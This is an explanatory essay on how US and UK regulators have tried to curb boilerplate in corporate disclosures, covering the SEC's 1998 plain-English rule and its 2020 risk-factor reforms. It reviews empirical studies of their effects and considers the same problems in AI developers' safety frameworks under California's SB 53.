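# Regulatory tools against boilerplate in corporate disclosure, and their use on AI safety frameworks

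## Boilerplate, mandated disclosure and AI safety frameworks

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires a company to publish information about itself and leaves readers to judge it. US securities law, which governs the sale and trading of shares and bonds, relies largely on it. Companies often meet the requirement with boilerplate, which is text so general or so widely copied that readers learn little from it about the company. Regulators in the US and the UK have been trying since the 1990s to get companies to write more useful disclosures. Since January 2026, California has similarly required the largest AI developers to publish an account of how they manage severe risks from their models.

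### What companies must publish, and why

The American system goes back to the Securities Act of 1933. Under some state laws, officials judged whether an investment was sound enough to sell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *The Laws That Govern the Securities Industry* that Congress instead wanted "investors, not the government" to decide whether a security is worth buying, and to have the facts they need to do so. The SEC sets the topics that public companies must cover, but its staff warn in the investor guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* that it does not vouch for what companies write. However, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and investors who lose money can sue over them.

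The two most relevant documents are the prospectus, which a company must give investors when it offers securities, and Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the SEC. Form 10-K covers the company's business, results, legal disputes and audited accounts, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must both certify it. Item 1A of the form contains the risk factors, passages that each describe one risk to the company or its securities. The SEC's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, limits them to "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky. In practice, according to the SEC's guide, companies use Item 1A to describe the risks, not what they are doing about them.

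A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. This depends on the company, since a $2 million lawsuit could bankrupt a small manufacturer but would hardly affect a large bank. The company's own managers and lawyers make the first decision, and they have a good deal of discretion because they have to guess what a reasonable investor would care about.

### Three things that go by one name

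Take an invented company that makes infusion pumps for hospitals. It could write this risk factor:

> We rely on third-party suppliers. Any interruption in supply could harm our business, financial condition and results of operations.

Or it could write this one:

> A single plant in Malaysia makes every motor in our pumps, which brought in 61% of our revenue in 2025. Our contract with the plant's owner expires in March 2027. We hold eleven weeks of stock, and approving a second plant would take us about fourteen months.

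Both are true, but only the second lets an investor compare eleven weeks with fourteen months. They differ in specificity, the degree to which a text names particular facts, amounts, dates, events or commitments. Researchers usually measure specificity with software that counts names and numbers. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, applied such a count to 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and found a median of about 51 specific terms per thousand words.

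Besides a lack of specificity, critics complain that companies share text with their peers and repeat their own from one year to the next, which the literature calls stickiness. To measure shared text, Dyer and colleagues looked for four-word phrases that were extremely common across all companies' reports in the same year. In the median report, 29% of the words were in sentences containing at least one such phrase. A single stock phrase is enough to count a whole sentence, so this does not mean that 29% of the report was worthless. To measure stickiness, they looked for eight-word phrases carried over from the same company's previous report, and the figure was 67%. Over the period studied, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The amounts of shared and repeated text both roughly tripled, while specificity fell.

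Repetition is the least clear-cut of these faults. If the plant in Malaysia is still the company's only one, last year's sentence about it is still correct. The text should change when the business does. *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (Brown and Tucker, 2011) tested whether this happens in the part of the 10-K where managers discuss results. It found that companies rewrote more after larger changes in their operations, but that the amount of rewriting fell over the years, as did the stock market's reaction to it.

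The three faults can also occur separately, so a regulator that fixes one may not fix the others. If the pump maker's stock falls to three weeks and it reprints the paragraph above unchanged, the text is specific and unlike any rival's, but it is wrong. Drug companies that all name the same regulator and the same statute score well on a count of names, but an investor still cannot tell them apart. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a study of risk factors in 10-Ks, reports a correlation of only 22% between unspecific wording and wording shared with industry peers.

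### Why a company may prefer vague text

Investors appear to find specific text useful. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), whose work the 2018 study reviews, found that more specific risk factors are associated with stronger market reactions and better risk assessments by analysts. Companies that still write vaguely presumably benefit from doing so.

The most obvious benefit of a broad warning is legal, because it covers more of what might go wrong. If the pump maker warns only about its Malaysian plant and a port strike then stops deliveries, a shareholder's lawyer can argue that nobody warned of port strikes. Each number a company includes is also one more claim that can turn out to be false. The 2018 study cites a partner at a US law firm who explained that companies make their risk factors "as all-encompassing as possible". Fear of lawsuits would matter less if judges and officials punished vagueness,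 but they have mostly tolerated it.

Copying offers similar safety. Wording that has already passed a review at another company is less risky than untested wording, and SEC staff specialise by industry, so an unusual passage may stand out to them. Large audit firms make copying easier. A director at one of the four largest told the researchers that his firm keeps a tagged database of risk factors, which it uses to help clients draft their own. The firm also tags the SEC's letters of criticism and can model how likely a client's text is to attract one.

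Companies also reuse last year's text because it is already written and their lawyers have approved it. This incentive is strongest when a company has little to report. Dyer and colleagues found that companies to which new disclosure rules were probably less relevant often responded with text particularly high in boilerplate and repetition. A disclosure duty that applies to every company will therefore produce some boilerplate even if no company is hiding anything.

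Secrecy is the motive hardest to dismiss, because some of what investors most want to know is just as useful to competitors. The specific paragraph about the pump motors would show competitors which plant to approach and when its contract runs out, and it would show the plant's owner how badly the company needs a renewal.

### How regulators can push back

Regulators have answered with tools of seven kinds, which differ in how they act on the people who write the document.

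| Kind of tool | How it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on style | Officials prescribe how to write: short sentences, everyday words | The SEC's plain-English rule of 1998 for prospectuses |
| Rules on content | Officials prescribe what to include, either by stating an aim (a principles-based requirement) or by naming the exact facts (a line-item requirement) | Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose outside the financial statements |
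| Review by officials | Staff read the document and ask the company to explain or change it | The SEC's comment letters |
| Conditional legal protection | The law shields a statement from liability if the company meets stated conditions (a safe harbour) | The US protection of 1995 for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings |
| Penalties | A regulator or court punishes misleading text | SEC cases over hypothetical-risk statements, which warn that something could happen when it already has |
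| Reports by an outside auditor | Someone other than the company writes the specific text | Critical audit matters, the especially difficult judgements that an auditor must describe in its public report |
| Public persuasion | A regulator criticises, praises and publishes examples, without giving orders | The campaigns of the UK's Financial Reporting Council against clutter in annual reports |

In theory, these tools address different motives. A style rule can shorten a vague sentence, but it leaves the drafter just as afraid of a lawsuit. A line-item requirement for a company-specific fact, such as headcount, makes copying another company's disclosure pointless. A safe harbour is meant to reverse the legal motive by offering protection in exchange for a real warning. Bringing in an auditor avoids relying on the company's motives, though auditors fear lawsuits too. The evidence on how well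 these tools work in practice is uneven.

### AI safety frameworks and the duty to follow them

An AI safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with building a biological weapon, and describes the developer's tests for them and the safeguards it applies when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, and they revise them often. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations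 now use, but notes that their scope and thresholds vary widely. Unlike risk rules in aviation or nuclear power, they typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

California made this custom a legal duty with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the company's internal use of its models. The frameworks address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single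 incident. The developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and the law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and the framework.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law does not specify which methods a company must put in its framework, but requires the company to follow those it includes. The developer therefore writes the promise that the state will hold it to, and a precise promise is easier to break. A developer can hardly break a promise to do "appropriate testing before release", but if it promises outside testers four weeks with each model, moving a launch forward by a few days would break that promise. *Why SB 53 Would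 Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, reads the law as allowing a company to declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it does not think them important.

Vagueness is a more serious problem in safety frameworks than in risk factors. A risk factor mostly describes the world, so a vague one is a poor warning. But a framework describes what the developer will do, and vague wording reduces what it is obliged to do. The other motives for boilerplate also apply to frameworks. The evaluation group METR (2025) has released a reusable model framework with example language and blanks to fill in. It could help a new developer produce a decent first draft, but it could also become a source of shared wording like the one companies already use for risk factors. Developers may also want secrecy, and SB 53 lets them redact what they must to protect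 trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. This shows that a developer can choose which of its promises fall under the duty to comply, though the separation does not in itself make the compliance document vague.

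The incentive to be vague has limits, though. ARI complains that a developer can drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. This also makes precise commitments less risky, since a developer that expects to break one can amend it first, though it must explain the change publicly. The risk from enforcement is also hard to judge. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. California also hasn't settled how precise it wants frameworks to be. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. New York and Illinois have already followed California's model.

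## The SEC's 1998 plain-English rule

The SEC had been asking for clearer prospectuses for three decades before it made detailed rules about style. In 1966 it urged companies to keep legal language out of prospectuses for employee benefit plans. In 1982 it began to require that every prospectus be clear and concise, and in 1991 it published advice on how to do this for one type of offering that was especially hard to understand. These measures brought no widespread improvement, as the SEC admitted in *Plain English Disclosure* (1998), the release that adopted the new rules, which took effect on 1 October 1998.

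In 1996, an SEC staff task force complained about legal boilerplate and repetition as well as dense writing. Most of the rules the SEC adopted in 1998 concerned wording, however, so their results give some idea of whether better style leads to more specific text.

### What Rule 421 requires

The new part, Rule 421(d), covers the front and back cover pages of a prospectus, the summary and the risk factors. The drafter must "substantially" follow six principles in these sections:

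- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday words
- the active voice
- tables or bullet lists for complex material, where possible
- no legal jargon or highly technical business terms
- no multiple negatives

When the SEC proposed the rule in *Plain English Disclosure* (1997), it observed that sentences of 60 to 100 words were fairly common in prospectuses, and suggested 25 to 30 words instead. It also printed passages before and after rewriting. One passage said that new debt would "rank pari passu with" a company's other senior debt, and the rewrite said it would "rank equally with" that debt. The rewrite is easier to read but contains the same information.

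Rule 421(b) applies to the whole prospectus. It calls for short sections, descriptive headings, few defined terms and little technical language. A note underneath lists four things to avoid, one of which is "Vague 'boilerplate' explanations that are imprecise and readily subject to different interpretations" (CustomsMobile, *Presentation of information in prospectuses*, a copy of the rule as it stood in August 2026).

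This wording targets vagueness, but weakly. Drafters "must" follow the six principles but only "should" avoid what is in the note. The note also doesn't explain what a precise explanation would contain. A lawyer can quickly check a draft for passive verbs but has no similar check for imprecision. The SEC stated that the plain-English requirements "do not affect the substance of the disclosures" companies must make, but the same package did regulate content by telling companies to leave out risks that could apply to anyone.

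### The pilot, the handbook and the power to delay

The SEC first tested the idea with volunteers. From the spring of 1996, its staff helped companies write in plain English and offered them a faster review, which took 10 days according to FindLaw. More than 75 companies had joined by early 1998. The SEC asked nine of them, chosen at random, about the experience, and six replied. Their legal and technical writing cost about 15% more, but their documents became 11% shorter on average. One company spent 75% longer on its prospectus and cut it by 35%. The SEC estimated an extra cost of about $7,200 per filing in the first year and expected that cost to disappear afterward. These figures come from six volunteers, and none measures whether the text became more informative.

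In August 1998 the SEC published *A Plain English Handbook*, which went further than the rule by advising drafters to question every item in the old document. Companies recycle so much text from earlier filings, it explained, that often nobody knows who wrote a passage or why it is there. In the preface, the investor Warren Buffett complained that after forty years of reading company filings, he often could not work out what they meant or, worse, "had to conclude that nothing was being said". The rule's six principles mostly deal with the first of these problems.

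The handbook was only advice, but SEC staff could enforce the rule by delaying a company's securities offering. A company cannot complete a public sale of securities until its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, takes effect. By default this happens 20 days after filing. According to an SEC policy statement in the Federal Register (2025), a company can postpone that date with a "delaying amendment" and later ask the staff to bring the filing into effect on a chosen date, which is called acceleration. Under the 1998 package, staff were to consider, before agreeing, whether the company had made a "bona fide effort" to follow the plain-English rule. If it had not, they could refuse until it rewrote the text, a delay that a company with banks and investors waiting has good reason to avoid.

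Some companies feared the rule would cause frequent delays. The SEC replied that its staff would look at whether the disclosure was clear and would not correct grammar. However, FindLaw reports that the SEC has sometimes made companies amend disclosures because of font size and badly structured sentences.

### Whether companies wrote more plainly

Companies did write more plainly after the rule, at least for a while. In *Regulation and financial disclosure*, Loughran and McDonald (2014) compared prospectuses and 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2009. They had already presented a measure of plain English, based on the SEC's guidance, at the Tinbergen Institute in *Measuring Readability in Financial Text* (2010). This kind of measure counts features that the SEC asked for or warned against, such as long sentences and legal jargon. Long sentences are far more common than double negatives, so the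 researchers put the counts on the same scale before combining them into one score.

Loughran and McDonald concluded that the rule substantively changed how managers wrote. For 10-Ks, by comparison, the SEC only encouraged plain English until 2005, when it extended the rules to such reports, according to IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016). After 1998, companies were more likely to improve the style of their 10-Ks shortly before issuing shares, and better-governed companies were more likely to comply. A company about to sell shares has to win over investors and get a prospectus past SEC staff, so encouragement seems to have worked best on companies that already had a reason to write clearly.

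In *Regulating Substance Through Form*, McClane (2018) studied 2,255 prospectuses from 1996 to 2010 for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. He gave each a plain-English score, using the same general method as Loughran and McDonald. He also measured copied text by comparing each prospectus with those of companies in the same industry that had gone public in the previous year. This measure compares how often each word occurs in two documents, and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). The average was 0.37.

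The table compares both measures before and after October 1998, with McClane's controls for factors such as industry, company age, bank and law firm.

| Part of the prospectus | Change in plain-English score | Change in similarity to recent IPOs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | +2.9 | −0.06 |
| Business description | +2.2 | −0.03 |
| Managers' discussion of results | +0.9 | −0.01 |
| Use of the money raised | +0.8 | −0.05 |
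| Whole document | +1.8 | −0.07 |

Copying in the risk factors fell moderately, by about a sixth of their average similarity of 0.36. McClane scaled every plain-English feature to a standard deviation of one, so if he added them up to get the plain-English points, the change in the risk factors is like three features each improving by one standard deviation.

Plain English improved most in the risk factors, which Rule 421(d) covered, and nearly as much in the business description, which it didn't. McClane attributes the improvement in the business description to spillover from the rule. That is plausible, since the same lawyers draft the whole document and the SEC had asked for plain English throughout. But every IPO prospectus came under the rule at the same time, so he had no exempt group for comparison, and some of the change may have had other causes.

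The improvement was also short-lived, which the averages don't show. Scores rose from January 1998, when the SEC announced the rule, until mid-2000, and then gradually fell. In the managers' discussion of results, they ended up well below where they had started. Copying fell until 2003 and then rose again. That year the SEC published guidance aimed specifically at boilerplate in the managers' discussion, and copying there then rose by 0.02 to 0.04 relative to the other sections. McClane suggests that lawyers who expected closer scrutiny chose wording they thought was safe.

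McClane has no firm explanation for the decline in plain English. Cost is an unlikely cause, because prospectuses with higher scores came with slightly lower legal fees. The SEC may have turned its attention elsewhere, particularly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added many disclosure requirements. The threat of delay may also have been weaker than it looked. If staff had often held up badly written filings, companies whose first drafts scored low should have waited longer, but he found no such link. However, staff usually send several rounds of comments on an IPO, so they could have asked for some rewriting without adding any time.

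### Whether it helped investors

McClane looked for signs that investors were unsure what a company was worth. One sign is a large jump in the share price on the first day of trading, which suggests that the banks had to sell the shares cheaply to attract buyers. When the similarity of the risk factors was 0.10 higher, the first-day jump was 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points larger. The company was also 3.7 to 3.9 points more likely to have revised its offer price. The probability of a shareholder class action within a year was 1.9 to 3.2 points higher, a large difference given the average of 4%.

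The plain-English score of the risk factors, which measures features such as sentence length, passive verbs and jargon, had no significant relationship with any of these outcomes. McClane concludes that "stylistic regulations work" and that there is evidence they matter, but his main results show only that copied text was associated with uncertainty and lawsuits. He acknowledges that even this association may not be causal, because riskier companies may copy more.

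Style may still matter to less expert readers. Large institutions buy most of the shares in an IPO, and they can pay analysts to read bad prose. Loughran and McDonald found that small investors traded more in companies with more readable 10-Ks. Plain English may therefore widen a document's audience without adding information.

### Readable text and specific text

Suppose the maker of infusion pumps from the previous section had written its warning about suppliers in the traditional style:

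> The Company's business, financial condition and results of operations could be materially and adversely affected by any interruption or delay in the supply of components by third parties upon which the Company is dependent.

A good editor could turn this into plain English:

> We buy parts from other companies. If they deliver late or stop, we could lose money.

The sentences are short, active and easy to follow, but an investor still doesn't know which parts are at risk, who makes them or how long the company could operate without them.

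The SEC might answer that this rewrite breaks the rule, which asks for "definite, concrete" words. In 1997 it warned that "it is not enough merely to translate information into clearer language". Its example was a company that blamed its losses partly on "certain significant, non-cash accounting charges". The rewritten version attributed them partly to the falling book value of goodwill from ten acquisitions. Goodwill is the premium a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its separate assets. The new wording is more specific, but the rewriter found the cause by searching the rest of the prospectus, which is a different job from shortening sentences. Concreteness is also the hardest principle to check. McClane notes that software can count most of the other features but cannot easily judge whether a word is concrete or vague.

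The opposite combination is possible too:

> The motors incorporated in the Company's pumps, which pumps generated 61% of its revenue in 2025, are manufactured exclusively at a single facility in Malaysia pursuant to an agreement the term of which expires in March 2027.

This is bad writing by the SEC's standards, but an investor learns far more from it than from the plain version.

Common readability formulas would wrongly rank the plain but empty warning above the clumsy but informative one. The best known, the Fog Index, is meant to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. It adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. The empty warning scores about 8 and the informative one about 25.

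The Fog Index also measures the readability of financial documents poorly. *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Loughran and McDonald, 2014) showed that its test for difficult words is misconceived for such documents and that sentence length is hard to measure in them. Like other formulas that come from the grading of school textbooks, it counts words such as "company", "revenue" and "management" as difficult, though any investor knows them. Filings are also full of lists, headings and abbreviations, which make it unclear where a sentence ends. Loughran and McDonald got better results from the size of the computer file, a crude measure that doesn't penalise ordinary business words. The SEC had considered using the Fog Index to find badly written filings, which would have rewarded companies for cutting long words whether or not they added any facts.

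Defenders of the rule reply that clear prose makes emptiness easier to see. The SEC argued in 1997 that omissions that go unnoticed in long, turgid documents become more obvious in plain English, so reviewers are more likely to catch them. The pump maker's warning supports this. The legal version seems to cover the subject, but readers of the plain version will immediately ask "which parts?"

If this effect were strong, better style should have led to more specific text. Copying in prospectuses fell after 1998, which is consistent with the reply. But copying in the risk factors started falling in 1997, before the rule existed, and kept falling for about three years after plain-English scores peaked. The SEC's instruction to drop generic risks could also explain some of the fall. Extending the rules to 10-Ks in 2005 did not reverse the decline in specificity that Dyer and colleagues found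 in those filings. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a large effect, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

This is probably because noticing that information is missing doesn't make a company disclose it. An investor who sees that the pump maker has named no supplier can decline to buy its shares, but this puts little pressure on the company if its competitors are equally vague. Drafters also still fear lawsuits. Companies in the pilot generally did not expect plain English to reduce their liability, because they thought investors sue over whether a company disclosed the important facts, however it worded them. The American Bar Association and others asked for legal protection for the simplified sections, and the SEC refused. The SEC's own staff are best placed to use the clearer text, because they can ask "which parts?" and hold up the offering until they get an answer.

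## Rules against generic risk factors

In its 1998 package, the SEC also told companies to leave out risk factors that could apply to any company. Many companies kept them in anyway, and in 2020 the SEC replaced the instruction with softer wording and several rules on how to organise the text.

### From guidance to Item 105

The SEC first published guidance on risk factors in 1964. According to *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), the SEC release that adopted the current rule, the agency has told companies ever since to concentrate on the risks that matter most. It called these the "principal" factors in 1982 and the "most significant" ones in 1998. The requirement was in Item 503(c) of Regulation S-K and at first covered only prospectuses. The SEC extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, as Krysa recounts in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor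 Reform*. In 2019 it moved the rule to Item 105, where it remains.

The 2005 extension applied the rule to 10-Ks, which SEC staff cannot delay as they can a prospectus because companies file them without waiting for approval. Companies also file a 10-K every year, so they now had the previous year's risk factors to start from.

Beatty and colleagues, whose study the SEC cites, found that the risk factors in 10-Ks became more than 50% longer between 2006 and 2014, while the other sections grew by about 10%. They argue that companies disclosed more immaterial risks as the danger of lawsuits increased during and after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2020 the SEC acknowledged that generic risks were "not uncommon", despite the instruction to leave them out.

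The instruction covered only risks that could apply to any company, so it did little about risk factors that were generic within an industry. For example, a maker of infusion pumps might warn that hospitals may spend less on equipment. Any maker of medical devices could say the same, but a bank couldn't, so the instruction didn't cover it. The SEC complained in 2020 that companies often used much the same risk factors as others in their industry.

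The instruction also targeted which risks companies disclose, though the problem is often how they describe them. Nearly every company could suffer a cyberattack, but a company that names the systems it depends on and says how long it could operate without them still gives investors information specific to its business.

### What the SEC changed in 2020

The current text took effect on 9 November 2020, as part of a package that also required companies to describe their workforce. The table compares the current text with the rule it replaced.

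| Element | Before November 2020 | Since November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to disclose | The "most significant" factors | The "material" factors |
| Generic risks | An instruction not to present them | Discouraged, but allowed at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors" |
| Organisation | Logical order, with a subcaption for each risk | The same, plus headings that group related risks |
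| Effect on the company | Explain how each risk affects the company or its securities | The same |
| Summary | None in most filings | Up to two pages if the risk factors are longer than 15 pages |

According to the SEC, the older rule instructs registrants, the companies that file with the agency, "not to present risks that could apply generically to any registrant". Under the new text, presenting risks that "could apply generically to any registrant or any offering is discouraged". The wording changes from a prohibition to advice, but the practical difference may be small because the same release also describes the older rule as one that "discourages" such risks. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, had asked the SEC to exclude generic statements instead.

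The new caption lets readers see which warnings are generic and skip them. But each company decides which of its warnings go under the caption, and the SEC declined to define the category. Several commenters said the line between general and specific risks would be hard to draw. Another, Allen Huang, warned that companies might call most or all of their risks specific, because a "general" label could weaken their legal protection for forecasts. The SEC replied that the label alone should not have this effect. It also encouraged companies to tie each risk to their own circumstances so they would not need the caption.

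Switching from "most significant" to "material" is an odd way to shorten disclosures, because "material" is the broader term. A company with forty material risks might call only ten of them most significant. The SEC hoped that companies would think harder about what a reasonable investor wants to know and so drop generic risks. But it also assured critics that the new word would not lead to "the disclosure of fewer risks". Some commenters, including the oil company Chevron, expected the change to make little difference to length.

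The SEC let companies choose their own headings and did not require them to rank their risks. Some investor groups wanted the most serious risks to come first, but an association of corporate advisers objected that ranking uncertain risks would be costly and could create liability.

The duty to explain how each risk affects the company comes closest to requiring specific text. The SEC relied on this duty when it rejected, as largely redundant, a proposal that companies explain why each generic risk is material and what their managers do about it. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because the pump maker can explain how a port strike would hurt it without mentioning any preparations for one. And since Item 105 doesn't require an amount, a date or a name, the company can also meet the duty, at least formally, by writing that a strike "could harm our business, financial condition and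 results of operations".

Under a 2020 SEC rule, a company whose risk factors run longer than 15 pages must put a bulleted or numbered list of its principal risks near the front of the filing. The SEC required this summary instead of limiting the section's length. It had considered a limit in the 1990s but dropped the idea after commenters objected, some of whom blamed long risk factors on the fear of lawsuits.

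### Longer risk factors

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California have tracked the rule's effects each year on the large US companies in the S&P 500. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2024) compared four years of reports from 434 companies with their reports from before the change. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026) added a fifth year for 427 companies.

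| Reports | Average pages of risk factors | Average number of risk factors | Companies with a summary | Companies using the general caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 12.2 | just under 31 | – | – |
| Year 1 | 13.3 | just over 31 | 22% | 33% |
| Year 2 | 13.6 | just under 31.4 | 23% | 32% |
| Year 3 | 13.6 | 31.5 | 24% | 32% |
| Year 4 | 13.7 | 31.5 | 24% | 31% |
| Year 5 | 14.3 | 32 | 28% | nearly a third |

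The average company had 12% more pages of risk factors in the reform's fourth year than before it, although the reform was meant to shorten them. The new summaries caused some of the increase, but Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi (2021) found in *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* that even without them, the first-year average was slightly over 12.5 pages, compared with about 12 before the reform.

COVID-19 makes the comparison hard to interpret. Companies filed the first reports under the new rule between November 2020 and May 2021, when the pandemic was at its height. Most of their previous reports dated from before the pandemic or from its first weeks. Many companies also added separate risk factors about climate change in these years. Kingsley and colleagues attribute part of the growth in the first two years to these two subjects, but they did not remove the text about them from their page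 counts. As with the plain-English rule, there is no exempt group for comparison, so risk factors might have grown even more without the amendments.

The later years are more informative because by then companies could have cut their pandemic text. Average length did not fall, and in the fourth year COVID-19 was still among the most common subjects under the general caption, while 273 of the 434 companies now mentioned risks from AI. Companies seem to add text about new concerns faster than they delete text about old ones.

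But longer risk factors can still be specific. The SEC reported that its staff had seen detailed accounts of how the pandemic affected companies' cash, suppliers and workers. Kingsley and colleagues found that the subcaptions of climate risk factors were mostly variants of "climate change could adversely impact our business", though the text beneath sometimes named exposed crops, regions or groups of customers. When describing the risk of labour disputes, some companies gave the share of staff under union contracts and the dates when those contracts would expire. These studies show that the reform did not make risk factors shorter, but none of them measured specificity across the whole text, so they don't show whether it made risk factors less generic.

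The general caption is also a poor measure of how many risk factors are generic. Kingsley and colleagues count its use as contrary to the SEC's advice, but a company that labels its generic risks is doing what the rule requires. The 136 companies that used the caption in the fourth year put just under five risk factors each under it. That is about 5% of all risk factors in the sample, which is implausibly low as an estimate of how many were generic. The first-year study found that every common subject under the caption, such as keeping talented staff or fluctuating share prices, also appeared under ordinary headings at other companies. Huang's prediction therefore looks largely right, though the studies did not test whether companies avoided the label for legal reasons.

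Companies adopted the headings, a requirement that is easy to check. Nearly half used them for the first time in the first year, and only six of 439 failed to comply. But more than 70 put at least 20 risk factors under a single heading, which does little to help readers find anything.

Broad wording may also help companies avoid updating their risk factors. SEC rules require them to report material changes each quarter. Kingsley and Jaconi examined the first quarterly reports that 427 companies filed after 2 April 2025, a period of rapid changes in US tariffs, and found that 333 reported no change to their risk factors. Tariffs may not have mattered much to some of them, and others may have covered the subject in a recent annual report. But a company that has always warned that "changes in trade policy could harm our business" can also claim that its warning still applies.

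### Staying under 15 pages

The 15-page threshold had a more visible effect. The SEC had foreseen that companies might shorten their risk factors to avoid writing a summary, and counted this as a benefit. It estimated that, averaged over all 10-Ks, summaries would take 0.67 hours to write and shorter risk factors would save 2.67 hours. It also recognised that the shorter risk factors might be less detailed.

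A threshold like the SEC's 15 pages makes avoidance easier to detect than a general instruction does. Without a threshold, the number of companies should change gradually with the length of their risk factors. Suppose 100 companies have between 14 and 15 pages of risk factors and 95 have between 15 and 16. If the SEC then introduces its threshold and the counts become 140 and 55, about 40 companies have probably shortened their risk factors to stay below it. Researchers call this pattern bunching. *Regulatory Thresholds and Compliance with Audit Requirements* uses it to study whether US nonprofits stay just below the size at which their state requires an audit.

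Bunching also avoids much of the problem with COVID-19. The pandemic gave companies more to write about, which should have pushed many of them above 15 pages, but it gave them no reason to gather just below that number. The method identifies a group of companies that probably changed their behaviour, but it cannot show which sentences they deleted, and a company can also save pages by using smaller type.

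Kingsley and colleagues found an early sign that companies were avoiding the rule. In the first year, 32 of the 439 companies cut their risk factors from more than 15 pages to 15 or fewer, and only one of the 32 provided a summary. A few companies would drop below 15 pages in an ordinary year, so some of the 32 may not have been avoiding the rule. But 79% of the companies lengthened their risk factors that year, which makes the cuts more striking.

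The SEC had estimated that about 40% of filers would exceed 15 pages, but only 19% of these companies did. Avoidance explains only part of the gap, because the figure would have been about 26% even if all 32 had stayed above 15 pages. The SEC's estimate came from a random sample of 100 companies and included prospectuses and companies outside the S&P 500, so it was not a precise forecast for this group.

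In a letter to the SEC, *Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Donelson, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) report that companies with risk factors just above 15 pages shortened them to get below that threshold after the rule took effect. The companies that appear to have done so had a combined market value of more than $2.6 trillion in 2021, equal to roughly 8% of the value of the S&P 500. This shows that large companies took part, but a few very large ones could make up much of the total, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

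The companies most sensitive to legal and regulatory risk were the most likely to shorten their text. These companies had recently received SEC comment letters about something other than their risk factors, or had a powerful general counsel (the head of the legal department). Donelson and colleagues conclude that they saw the summary as a legal danger. The SEC had not explained what an adequate summary would contain, and nobody knew how courts would treat one. A company could be sued over a risk it left out of its summary.

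The SEC expected nearly the opposite. It thought that companies with long risk factors written for legal protection would be less likely to shorten them. The evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits can also make a company cut its text, if the alternative is an unfamiliar document. Another possible explanation is that a powerful general counsel is better at spotting a requirement the company can avoid and at getting colleagues to agree to the cuts.

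### Whether the summary helped investors

Kingsley and colleagues found that in the first year, most companies that wrote a summary repeated all or nearly all of the subcaptions from the text that followed, often word for word and in the same order. Only 21 companies ranked their risks or listed fewer than half of them. Donelson and colleagues also found that most summaries repeated the subcaptions.

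Copying the subcaptions was the safest way to comply, because it left nothing out and added no new claims. It also made the summary no more specific than the subcaptions. If the pump maker's subcaption is "We depend on third-party suppliers", its summary will not mention the plant in Malaysia, even if the paragraph under that subcaption describes the plant in detail.

Donelson and colleagues found no evidence that summaries improved the information available to investors. They also found no sign that summaries help or harm investors, using several measures of how the market responded when companies shortened their risk factors. The deleted text may therefore have had little value. Hope, Hu and Lu's finding that markets react more strongly to specific risk factors gives this some support, since large cuts to specific text should have drawn a response. But investors may also have overlooked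 the cuts, or the effects may have been too small to detect.

An experiment described in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* also supports this. Researchers gave 100 small investors a modified 10-K. Adding a summary in the SEC's style did not significantly change how risky they thought the company was (p = 0.456). Linking each risk to the related figures in the accounts raised their estimates when the risk warranted it (p = 0.007). A sample of 100 could miss a small benefit from the summary, but the result suggests that these readers had more trouble working out what a risk meant for the company's finances than finding it in the text. The links made no significant difference to 92 professional investors, who may already make such connections themselves.

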